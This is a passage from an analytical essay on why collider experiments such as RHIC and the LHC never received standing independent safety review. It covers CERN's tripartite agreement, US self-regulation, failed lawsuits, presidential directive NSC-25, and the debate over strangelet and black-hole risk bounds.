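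Roy presents the outcome as a success for safety, but is wary of what it implied about CERN's status. In the slides, Roy describes CERN and France as partners "on equal footing" rather than operator and authority, but concedes that the convention's wording suggests otherwise. Roy also advises international organisations never to waive their rights, "for example by agreeing to abide by a national licensing scheme". CERN's safety staff were willing to be inspected, but did not want anyone to conclude that the inspectors could refuse permission.

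France, Switzerland and CERN replaced the older arrangements with a single agreement, which ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) announced that November. The Swiss Federal Council (2010) gives 16 September 2011 as the date it took effect. Until then, different rules had applied on the French and Swiss sides of what was technically one machine. The draft that CERN (2010) put to its Council sets out the division of labour:

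- CERN writes the safety rules. The French and Swiss authorities certify that these protect people as well as national regulations would, taking CERN's operating needs into account.
- The three parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call a meeting.
- The authorities visit the site on dates and themes agreed with CERN, with extra visits if circumstances call for them.
- After a visit the authorities may make observations or requests. CERN must respond to them, but the text does not say that it must comply.
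- CERN must supply an impact study and a preliminary safety file when it designs a new facility, and a full safety file before it switches the facility on. It must also update the file before any modification with a significant effect on safety.

The agreement applies its definition of safety only within a scheme for facilities that use ionising radiation. Read on its own, the definition might extend to a strangelet, because it covers all the technical and organisational measures that guarantee risk-free operation "for personnel, other people and the environment" and prevent accidents. A lawyer could argue that the destruction of the Earth by a strangelet would be an accident. But the standards listed in the agreement come mainly from European and international rules on radiation, radioactive waste and its transport. CERN reports significant events on a scale designed for nuclear incidents,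 and the French and Swiss officials who attend the meetings are specialists in nuclear safety and public health.

According to Roy, the LHC safety report of 2007 had a chapter on worst-case scenarios, alongside others on nuclear risks and waste. Roy's outline does not list the scenarios, but CERN's public safety page cites no regulator on black holes. The inspectors' work probably covered only radiation and ordinary accidents.

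The oversight of radiation at CERN looks fairly good by the five marks of standing independent review, which sharpens the contrast with the 2008 reviews of black holes and strangelets.

| Mark | Radiation and ordinary accidents, since the 2010 agreement | Black holes and strangelets, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor does not choose reviewers | Yes: French and Swiss authorities | In part: the Council's own outside advisers checked a report by CERN's theorists |
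| Sponsor does not control the trigger | Largely: new facilities and significant modifications | No: CERN management commissioned the report, and the Council's president the check |
| Legal basis | Yes: an international agreement | None for the safety review itself |
| Power to delay or forbid | Weak: certification of rules, requests, and the host states' security clauses | None |
| Fresh look after changes | Yes: updated safety file | In part: new evidence prompted the report |

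CERN's legal status therefore did not rule out outside review. Its member states and hosts negotiated such a review for radiation, a known hazard, and wrote it into a treaty that respects the laboratory's immunity. Even for radiation, the power to forbid is the weakest part of the review. The 2010 agreement allows host states to take appropriate measures for their security, "which may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities", but does not mention ordering a suspension.

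### What the CERN Council could have done

No international agency regulates accelerators. *The Black Hole Case* imagines a "Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration" and notes that a court could easily stop a machine that broke the agency's rules. The only body with general authority over CERN is its own Council, which had more power to create a reviewer than discussions of CERN's immunity suggest.

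The convention requires the Council to set up a Scientific Policy Committee and a Finance Committee, and allows it to create whatever other subordinate bodies it needs. Creating such a body and defining its task requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states, which in 2008 meant 14 of 20. Commissioning a single outside study would have been easier, since the Council decides most questions by a simple majority of the states voting.

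The Council could also have given such a body influence over experiments. It must approve each major new programme, and any later change to a programme's definition, by the same two-thirds majority. When it approves a programme, it sets the administrative and other conditions for running it, so it could have made a favourable safety review one of those conditions. It could still do so for the Future Circular Collider. Another article lets the Council cooperate with outside organisations by a two-thirds vote, so it would not have had to rely on its own advisers. Because the Council can waive CERN's immunity, it could also have let a court or an arbitrator hear a dispute about the review's result.

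The CERN Council could have created a permanent panel with a fixed trigger for review and a say in approving programmes, which would have gone well beyond what CERN had. The panel would not have been fully independent, because it would have answered to the Council, and the member states pay for CERN and want its machines to run. Putting the panel's powers beyond the Council's reach would have required an amendment to the convention, which every member state must accept in writing.

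CERN's defenders have answered that the Council already provides this oversight. When Cartlidge asked the laboratory about its critics for *Law and the end of the world* (2010), its communications chief, James Gillies, replied that the Council must endorse all of CERN's operations and that the Scientific Policy Committee consists of scientists from outside CERN. Both points are correct, and they weaken the claim that nobody had authority over CERN. In 2008 the governments that could have demanded more had the safety reports and were satisfied. Missing jurisdiction explains why no outsider could impose a review on CERN, but not why the insiders who could have created one did not.

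### Self-regulation in the United States since 1946

Brookhaven is a laboratory of the Department of Energy, a federal agency under the authority of Congress, and no treaty protects it. Johnson traces its freedom from outside safety regulation to 1946, when Congress replaced the Manhattan Project with a permanent agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress authorised the Commission to make rules for its own activities to minimise danger to people and property. The Commission therefore regulated itself, setting and enforcing the safety rules for the activities it ran.

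In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its regulatory work went to a new independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC received authority over commercial nuclear power and commercial uses of nuclear material, but almost none over the government's own laboratories, so the split changed little for them. The exceptions were mostly facilities tied to the commercial industry, such as demonstration reactors that supply power commercially, and some long-term stores of radioactive waste. Waste stores that the government used for research and development were exempt.

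The department and its predecessors had regulated themselves poorly. Johnson lists radioactive waste buried in cardboard boxes, millions of gallons of waste that entered groundwater, and experiments in which researchers injected people with plutonium without their knowledge. None of this involved colliders, but it gave Congress reason to doubt that the department could supervise itself.

In the 1990s legislators proposed transferring regulation of the Department of Energy's facilities to other agencies, chiefly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC ran a pilot programme, and its task force favoured the change in its 1999 report, NUREG-1708. The task force wrote that outside regulation would "eliminate the inherent conflict of interest arising from self-regulation", and expected it to bring the laboratories' safety culture up to the level of commercial industry and to increase public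 confidence in the department. Brookhaven's director appointed the RHIC panel that same year.

The reform stalled, and the department still regulated itself when Johnson wrote in 2016. Johnson does not say why the reform stalled. The conflict of interest was well known, the harms had already happened, a bill existed, and the agency that would have taken over had tested the idea and recommended it. If all this was not enough to bring in an outside regulator, a speculative danger that most physicists dismissed had little chance of doing so.

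Congress was not the only body that could have acted. The department inherited the power to make rules for its own facilities, and could have used it to require a safety study before any new accelerator started, and another whenever an upgrade changed the collisions substantially. The reviewers would still have been the sponsor's choice, but the rule would have covered RHIC's later move to copper and uranium nuclei. (A White House rule of 1963 did require outside review of certain large experiments; a later section takes it up.)

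### Why the courts did not fill the gap

American courts can sometimes stop a dangerous activity that no regulator covers, but under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a federal laboratory without the government's consent. Congress consented to many kinds of suit in two 1946 statutes, but Johnson argues that neither covers risky government experiments. The Administrative Procedure Act deals mainly with agencies that govern other people by writing rules or deciding cases. A private university could in principle run a collider, and the act applies little to such activities. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for money after an injury, which would be useless if an experiment destroyed the world, and it excludes decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion.

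Johnson thinks this gap is accidental. Both laws predate the era of very large government experiments, and when Congress passed them, the public did not yet know that scientists had worried about Trinity igniting the atmosphere. Johnson also thinks a determined judge could still find a basis for review in the Administrative Procedure Act, but nothing obliges a court to look for one.

The lawsuits against the two colliders all ran into procedural obstacles. Wagner's first suit, filed in San Francisco in May 1999, asked for an order to stop RHIC because of the risk of death. The government pleaded sovereign immunity, but according to Cartlidge the court dismissed the case because a Californian court had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York. A New York court then dismissed Wagner's second suit, filed in 2000, because the Californian one was still active. A Swiss suit filed against the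 LHC in 2008 failed because of CERN's immunity. A German plaintiff sued to make Germany use its membership of CERN to prevent operation at full power. The suit failed, and in early 2009 the plaintiff had a complaint pending before the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to halt the machine in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the United States had to prepare an environmental impact statement first because it helped to pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor found the American share in the project too small for the environmental law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in the political process. Cartlidge reported that, as of February 2010, no court had ruled on the merits of a suit against the LHC.

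Better-prepared plaintiffs might have got further. *The Black Hole Case* points out that CERN's treaty immunities do not apply in the United States, and argues that an Illinois court could have claimed jurisdiction because Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, handles part of the LHC's data. The Swiss and French agreements also require CERN to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. Apparently nobody had tried this by late 2009, and it might have achieved little, since CERN would have controlled the form of the proceedings. In a later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, Johnson insists that if an experiment destroyed the Earth, it would be a failure of law and not of science.

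Even a successful lawsuit would have been a poor substitute for a regulator. The environmental law that Wagner and Sancho relied on could at most have forced a pause while officials wrote a report. A court also acts only when someone sues, and usually late. The Hawaii case was decided in 2008, when the LHC was already built.

### Authority over a laboratory and authority over a risk

Missing jurisdiction was an obstacle at both laboratories in that neither had an outside regulator by default, and changing that took effort. It took considerable effort at CERN, where a permanent panel would have needed the agreement of 14 governments, and anything the Council could not later abolish would have needed all 20. The rules that created this difficulty also served a good purpose unrelated to safety.

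At Brookhaven the explanation is close to circular. No regulator had authority over RHIC because Congress had not given any regulator that authority, although it had split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for the sake of commercial reactors and considered going further in the 1990s. The law does not explain why legislators left the gap open. If legal immunity had been the decisive obstacle to independent review, Brookhaven, which had no treaty, would probably have faced tougher scrutiny than CERN. But the two laboratories ended up with very similar reviews, and only the LHC's went on to a permanent committee of outside scientists, while RHIC's stopped with the director's panel.

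If the 1990s reform had passed, the NRC might still have inspected Brookhaven's shielding and waste without asking about strangelets, much as the French institute seems to have done with the LHC. The NRC's pilot programme concerned the department's nuclear facilities, and its expertise was in reactors and radioactive material. French inspectors had a treaty, two years and an 832-page safety report, but the question of black holes still went to five physicists chosen by CERN. A regulator takes up a risk when its mandate covers that risk, it employs people who can assess it, and it considers the danger large enough to spend time on.

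## The 1963 American rule that large experiments need White House review

On 17 April 1963, President John F. Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 235, which ordered federal agencies to submit certain large experiments to the White House before running them. The order was broad enough to cover an experiment that might produce a strangelet. Because of it, the claim that independent review was "never" institutionalized needs a qualification, at least for the United States. A successor to the order was in force when Brookhaven prepared to start RHIC, and apparently still is.

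### How the 1963 review worked on paper

The text, the White House's *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963), went to eleven officials, among them the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and the National Science Foundation. It covered large experiments that might have "significant or protracted effects on the physical or biological environment", and laid down a sequence:

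1. The head of the agency that proposes the experiment notifies the President's science adviser, early enough that the government can still modify, postpone or cancel it.
2. The agency writes a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible direct and indirect effects.
3. The science adviser reviews this material, to make sure that the need for the experiment justifies the possible harm.
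4. The adviser recommends a course of action to the President. If the information is inadequate, the adviser can ask the agency for more studies or undertake an independent one.
5. The President decides. No experiment that may have significant or protracted adverse effects can go ahead without the President's prior approval.

If an experiment might cause harm outside the United States, the government could also consult the National Academy of Sciences and, where appropriate, international scientific or intergovernmental bodies. The science adviser would recommend whether to do so after talking to the sponsoring agency and the State Department. For experiments with major implications for national security, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the President's national security adviser chose the procedure case by case. The public would hear about an experiment only after it was approved,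 and only as far as security allowed.

The most unusual part of Kennedy's order is what triggered a review. The order also covered any experiment that by its nature could lead people at home or abroad to allege such effects, "even though the sponsoring agency feels confident" that the allegations would be wrong. Every sponsor of an existential-risk experiment has felt confident, so these experiments will never be reviewed if a review starts only when the sponsor thinks there may be a danger. The 1963 rule instead required a review if a serious accusation was foreseeable, and left the reviewers to judge whether it was true.

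Such a rule would also have eased the dilemma Brookhaven's director faced in 1999, because an automatic review isn't a sign that anyone at the laboratory is worried.

The trigger had a serious weakness, though, because the agency had to predict whether its own experiment would attract allegations and then report itself. Nobody outside the government could start a review by making an allegation. The White House also classified the memorandum as confidential, so critics of an experiment could not have cited it at the time.

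### What may have prompted it

The memorandum does not explain its timing, but two controversies over experiments in space are plausible causes. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion created a belt of trapped radiation that damaged several satellites. The American military also planned, in Project West Ford, to put hundreds of millions of hair-thin copper wires into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers in several countries objected that the wires might spoil their observations. The first attempt to spread them failed in 1961, and the second succeeded in May 1963, a few weeks after Kennedy signed the memorandum.

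The text fits both cases. It uses atmospheric nuclear tests as its example and provides for foreign complaints and international consultation, and the Kennedy Library's copy comes from a file on space activities. West Ford fits the clause on allegations especially well, because its sponsors were sure that the wires would do no lasting harm. This evidence is circumstantial and does not establish what Kennedy or his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had in mind.

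### Carter's directive and the plutonium launches

Kennedy had already involved the White House in another hazard, the launch of spacecraft that carry plutonium. Their generators make electricity from the heat of the decaying plutonium, which an accident at launch or re-entry could scatter. *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) traces the review of such launches to the early 1960s. In 1961, before the first of these generators was launched, Kennedy reserved for himself the first official announcement of any launch of a nuclear power system. The agencies then worked out a safety review among themselves, which was formally in place by 1965 according to *Nuclear Launch Safety Approval Processes for U.S. Missions* (Wilcox, 2010).

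On 14 December 1977, President Jimmy Carter's administration replaced both of Kennedy's orders with a single directive covering both subjects, Presidential Directive NSC-25, whose text Buenconsejo and colleagues reprint. The first eight paragraphs deal with experiments and keep most of the 1963 procedure. Notices now went to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, who had to consult the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality.

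Some of the changes narrowed the rule. Allegations now counted only if the agency could "reasonably" expect them. The President's approval was now required only for experiments with "particularly serious or protracted" adverse effects, and the head of the sponsoring agency could approve less serious cases. The directive contains no guidance on how to classify an experiment that critics call catastrophic and its sponsor calls harmless. However, it also extended the rule beyond environmental effects to effects on "other areas of public or private interest".

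The ninth paragraph set up a separate procedure for nuclear material in space, and this became the part that agencies used. It required the President's approval for any launch carrying more than 20 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of the most toxic radioactive materials. A panel from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and NASA would first evaluate the risk. The director of OSTP could then approve the launch unless the case seemed to need the President's attention.

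Plutonium in space was a proven hazard by then. In 1964 a Navy satellite failed to reach orbit and burned up with nearly a kilogram of plutonium on board, releasing about 20,000 curies into the atmosphere. Buenconsejo and colleagues report no threat to health, but engineers redesigned later generators to survive re-entry intact. In 1968 two generators survived the destruction of their rocket undamaged, and NASA reused the fuel.

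The launch review took an average of 6.5 years and cost about $40 million per mission, including emergency planning, according to Buenconsejo and colleagues. Nobody had defined how much analysis was enough, so teams kept going until they ran out of resources. OSTP then had little time to read the results, and everyone expected it to approve. Buenconsejo and colleagues call presidential approval "a functional formality", so none of these procedures should be judged by its text alone.

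On 20 August 2019 President Donald Trump replaced the ninth paragraph with new rules, in the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. They sort launches into three tiers:

- **Tier I** covers smaller quantities of radioactive material. The head of the sponsoring agency can authorise the launch.
- **Tier II** covers larger quantities, reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, and some launches with a higher risk of exposing the public. The agency head still decides, but a permanent board from several agencies must first review the safety analysis.
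- **Tier III** covers reactors with more highly enriched fuel, and launches with at least a one-in-a-million chance of giving any member of the public more than 25 rem, a unit of radiation dose. These need the President's authorisation, which the director of OSTP can usually give.

The memorandum also set targets for acceptable risk. For instance, the probability of an accident that exposes anyone to more than 25 rem should not exceed 1 in 100,000. By comparison, Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural background radiation (Ambrose, 2019, *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*). The RHIC panel, however, declined to name an acceptable probability for an accident that would kill everyone.

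### Whether RHIC fell under the rule

NSC-25 was in force in 1999, and its paragraphs on experiments very probably were too. The White House memorandum of 2019 describes the directive as "modified" in May 1995 and May 1996, then replaces the ninth numbered paragraph, on nuclear launches. That paragraph was also the ninth in 1977, so the two amendments seem to have left the eight before it in place. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) and Buenconsejo and colleagues both described the duty to submit risky experiments as current, but this is weaker evidence than the numbering because both works rely on the 1977 text.

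Trump's 2019 memorandum changed only the ninth paragraph of the directive. *The National Space Transportation Policy*, which the White House issued in August 2026, overrides earlier directives that conflict with it. But it deals with matters such as launch sites and markets, and the only directive it revokes dates from 2013. The duty to submit experiments for White House review therefore appears to stand as of December 2026.

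RHIC fits the wording of NSC-25 well. A federal agency, the Department of Energy, was responsible for it, and the feared effect on the physical environment was about as large as possible. By the summer of 1999 the allegations had already been made, in Wagner's lawsuit and the *Sunday Times* story. The first collisions were still months away, so there was time to postpone them.

The department could have argued that the directive did not cover RHIC. The directive applies to an agency that "proposes to undertake" an experiment, and RHIC was almost finished when the public heard about strangelets. The directive also does not define "large-scale", a term that fits copper wires in orbit better than collisions between single nuclei in a tunnel. The first argument is not very convincing, because the department could have foreseen the question while RHIC was still a proposal. Physicists had discussed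 similar fears about the Bevalac in the 1970s, and Hut and Rees had published their analysis of vacuum decay in 1983.

It is unclear whether the department ever notified OSTP about RHIC. The White House does not routinely publish its correspondence with agencies, so the department could have followed the rule without any notice appearing in the public debate. The same uncertainty applies to the Bevalac. Carter's administration issued NSC-25 only weeks before Harvey's committee met at Berkeley in January 1978, but there had been no public allegations about that machine.

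If the department had sent a notice in 1999, the White House would have chosen the reviewers instead of Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, who commissioned the RHIC review. This would have made less difference from 2001, when President George W. Bush appointed Marburger science adviser and head of OSTP. Marburger stayed until 2009, and any notice about an upgrade to RHIC during those years would have gone to the person who had already judged the original machine safe to start.

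The directive was less suited to the LHC because CERN is not an American agency, and the White House could at most have reviewed the American contribution.

### The rule against the five marks

On paper, Kennedy's memorandum came closer to standing independent review than any of the reviews that physicists held at Berkeley, Brookhaven or CERN.

| Mark | Memorandum 235, 1963 | NSC-25 on experiments, 1977 | Nuclear launches since 2019 |
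|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor does not choose reviewers | Largely: the President's science adviser | Largely: OSTP, with the environmental council's chairman | In part: several agencies name the board, which can include the sponsor |
| Sponsor does not control the trigger | In part: the rule defines it, but the agency reports itself | In part: as in 1963, with "reasonably" added | Largely: type and quantity of nuclear material, plus the sponsor's own risk estimates |
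| Legal basis | In part: a presidential order | In part: a presidential order | In part: a presidential order, alongside environmental law |
| Power to delay or forbid | Yes: the President | Yes for the gravest cases; otherwise the agency's head | Yes in Tier III; otherwise the agency's head |
| Fresh look after changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes: every mission needs a safety report |

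The first and third rows need some caution. The science adviser is independent of the sponsoring agency but serves the same President, who may want the experiment to go ahead. A presidential order binds the agencies, but any later president can withdraw it, and outsiders may be unable to enforce it. The 2019 White House memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

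### Why the launch review stayed in use

Launches gave officials repeated reasons to apply the ninth paragraph. Ambrose cites a count of 47 nuclear power systems, and hundreds of small plutonium heaters, on 31 American missions since 1961. These missions are infrequent, but each has a launch date by which someone must decide whether to approve the launch. Officials can also check the amount of radioactive material, whereas a clause about possible allegations requires them to judge what the public might say.

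NASA gave the task to its nuclear flight safety assurance manager. *Coordinate Nuclear Launch Safety Approval (NLSA) Process* (Lyver, 2006) explains in 24 pages how to do it. The manager sorts each mission into one of five bands by its possible effect on health, and each band has its own paperwork. The manager can approve missions in the two lowest bands without further approval, while the other three need approval from NASA's safety chief, its Administrator and OSTP respectively. The instructions are detailed enough to cover the smoke detectors aboard the Space Shuttle. NSC-25 assigns its other duties to "the head of any agency" that proposes a risky experiment, who may never have heard of the rule.

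Regular use also gave some people an interest in the procedure. Protesters sued unsuccessfully to stop the 1997 launch of the Saturn probe Cassini, which carried 33 kilograms of plutonium. Mission planners complained about delays, and the 2019 reform addressed some of their complaints. In April 2026 the White House (2026) told NASA to have a reactor for the Moon's surface ready to launch by 2030, and asked agencies to look for efficiencies in safety analysis and launch approval. A government that wants to launch reactors has a reason to keep the approval process working, even if it mainly wants the process to be faster.

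The launch review may have survived more because of plutonium's record of accidents than because of NASA's paperwork. Rock samples from Mars partly test this explanation, because they pose a possible risk with no record of accidents. Nobody knows whether Mars has organisms that could harm life on Earth. NASA has an Office of Planetary Protection for this risk, and its 2021 requirements call for considering NSC-25 when a mission returns samples, according to *Mars Sample Return Planning* (Harrington, 2022). An office can apparently keep a rule under consideration without a past accident, but it has not made the rule easy to use. Some specialists interviewed for *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019) complained that sample return still had no clear approval process.

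## Very low probabilities as a reason to stop reviewing

NASA keeps an office for the risk from Mars samples, although nobody knows how likely they are to carry anything harmful. Collider physicists, by contrast, believed they knew the probability of a disaster, and that it was so close to zero that a permanent reviewer seemed pointless. A reviewer would have had almost nothing to do, and would have added expense and delay without improving safety. If the physicists were right, governments had a good reason not to create one.

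### Why physicists saw nothing to review

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out in their RHIC report that a strangelet could do harm only if several independent, well-supported expectations were all wrong. One model they considered treats the debris of a collision as a hot gas. It fitted the particle counts from an older, lower-energy accelerator at Brookhaven, and implied that a strangelet about as heavy as a neon nucleus would appear once in 2 × 10^27 collisions. The plan for RHIC was 2 × 10^11 collisions. At that rate, the chance of making even one such strangelet was about 1 in 10^16, and in this model higher energies make strangelets rarer. To do harm, the strangelet would also have to be long-lived and negatively charged.

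The case is at least as strong for black holes. Jaffe and colleagues found that even if all the energy of a RHIC collision were squeezed into the smallest plausible space, it would fall short of what is needed to form a black hole by a factor of 10^22. The LHC required more analysis. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) expected any black hole produced there to decay within about 10^-27 seconds, but also examined what would happen if it didn't.

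The survival of the Earth and the Sun is evidence that charged black holes are harmless, so a dangerous black hole would have to be neutral and not decay. But a black hole made from quarks usually starts with a charge. Similar quantum principles imply that it would lose this charge and that it would decay, so a theory that ruled out the decay would probably leave the black hole charged.

Giddings and Mangano assumed the odd combination anyway and calculated how fast a stable, neutral hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance below which extra dimensions change how gravity behaves. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter in the solar system's natural lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet astronomers know of such stars that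 are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments covers every possible distance. The calculation also used the fastest possible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the stars. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever".

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), no physicist had published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. If that figure is even roughly right, an independent reviewer would have nothing to add.

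Physicists have also kept checking without a regulator prompting them. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the LHC analysis for a collider about as powerful as the proposed Future Circular Collider. They calculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and what similar holes would do to dense stars, and ruled out stable holes with an electric charge.

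### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

Strangelets are harder to dismiss, because nobody can calculate the properties of strange matter reliably. So in 1999 two groups used observations to set an upper bound on the risk from RHIC.

Jaffe and colleagues started with the Moon. They assumed that every suitable collision has the same small chance of making a dangerous strangelet. Multiplying that chance by the number of such collisions on the Moon in 5 billion years, and by the share of strangelets that would come to rest without breaking up, gives the expected number of intact strangelets. If that number were far above one, the Moon would almost certainly have turned into strange matter by now, so the chance per collision must be low enough to keep the number at about one or less. Multiplying the highest such chance by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives an upper bound on the risk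 from its whole ten-year programme.

The bound depends heavily on which lunar collisions resemble RHIC's collisions of gold with gold. The Moon's soil contains plenty of iron but very little gold, and nuclei as heavy as gold are rare among cosmic rays. The panel worked through four cases:

| Lunar collisions that count as comparable | Bound, October 1999 | Bound, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
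| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The panel took the first row most seriously because it thought that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was nearly as good a test as gold. The revised bounds are ten times tighter because the panel now allowed for the possibility that strangelets made at RHIC would break up too. The last row, which comes closest to RHIC's conditions, provides no reassurance.

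Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used the stars instead, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They counted only nearly head-on collisions between cosmic rays in open space, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Their derivation runs as follows, with p for the chance that one RHIC-like collision makes a slow strangelet:

1. Over 10 billion years, such collisions would have left about 10^-41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
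2. A star like the Sun forms from the matter in about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so it would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets.
3. A typical galaxy has 25 billion stars, and about five of them explode every thousand years. If strangelets cause fewer than half of these explosions, p must be below 10^-19.
4. RHIC was to make 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the risk is below 2 × 10^-9 a year, or 1 in 500 million.

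Kapusta, summarising a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner, gives a different yearly bound of 1 in 5 million. The original paper by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz contains a basis for both figures. Its main result is 1 in 500 million, while the weaker bound matches a case they considered unnaturally pessimistic, in which a strangelet consumes a star so slowly that astronomers could overlook a hundred times as many dying stars.

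The same method gave a much weaker bound on the risk from colliding heavy nuclei at the LHC. Those collisions have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's, and cosmic rays that match them are far rarer. This shrinks the safety margin by a factor of about 50,000, leaving a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz suggested improving this bound before the LHC ran. They noted that the margin would grow by a factor of 100 billion if iron collisions were as good a test as lead collisions.

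### Kent's corrections

In the first version of its report, the RHIC panel wrote that the second and third cases in the table left "a comfortable margin of error". Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected that nobody should describe an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth that way. The panel withdrew the phrase and tightened the bound to 1 in 100,000. Kent gives this history in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003).

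A note that Kent added in 2015 suggests how four capable physicists could have made such a mistake. They had calculated that if RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that is e^-10,000, or effectively zero. But this rules out only a near-certain disaster at RHIC. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average, and its chance of survival would be e^-1, or 37 percent. The Moon's survival is therefore compatible with a risk that no government would knowingly accept.

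Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a similar mistake when they concluded from their yearly bound that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over that period, a risk of 1 in 500 million a year amounts to one expected catastrophe and a 63 percent chance of at least one. The bound showed only that an early disaster was unlikely. In the first version of its report, the RHIC panel went further and said the bound was a factor of 10^8 below the level required for safety. That standard would have allowed a machine with a 20 percent chance of destroying the Earth each year.

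Kent also made an error in his 2003 paper, overstating the panel's weakest bound by a factor of two. The mistake stood for twelve years, until Eric Johnson, the law professor who studied RHIC, asked about it. It did not affect the argument, but it shows how easily a wrong number can go uncorrected in this literature.

The bounds also depended on assumptions that might be false. Playing devil's advocate, Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways they could fail. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets, the Moon provides no limit, whatever speed the strangelets have. The argument from stars fails if strangelets become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, the most common matter in space, but grow when they absorb heavier nuclei on Earth. These possibilities are far-fetched, and in ordinary research a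 physicist would rightly ignore them. But anyone who relies on a bound of 1 in 50 million has to be about that sure that all its assumptions are true, and neither group tried to show that such confidence was justified.

### What would count as negligible

Both groups calculated upper bounds, so the true risk could be lower or even zero. Kent stressed that it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But Kent argued that when someone offers a bound as sufficient reassurance, the right test is whether people would still go ahead with the experiment if the risk were as high as the bound.

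The star bound of 1 in 50 million over ten years allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion, and the panel's revised bound of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd".

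Regulators of more familiar hazards similarly multiply probability by harm. British guidelines for radioactive waste asked operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below 1 in a million a year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent scaled this limit to an event that would kill everyone and got about 10^-15 a year, or 10^-22 if future generations count. According to Johnson, US environmental and drug agencies often act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

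Nobody set a limit on the acceptable probability of catastrophe for colliders in advance. A figure exists for the Trinity test, but it is poorly supported. In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly recalled a decision to stop if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and said the calculated chance was slightly lower. The surviving analysis contains no such estimate. Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary in 2000, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

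People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed one possible standard, the "asteroid test", which a new risk would pass if it were smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid. Kent put that natural risk at about 1 in a billion a year, but objected that an unavoidable danger does not excuse an avoidable one, just as a company that kills 10,000 people a year cannot defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. The asteroid example also weakens the argument that a low probability makes an institution pointless. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that governments spend large sums on assessing asteroid risk. The comparison is limited, though, because asteroids are known to hit the Earth, while nobody has ever seen a strangelet.

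### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a more general reason to distrust very small numbers. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

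The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under 10^-9, and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. The total is slightly more than 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the chance of a mistake, so lowering the report's figure further would barely reduce the total.

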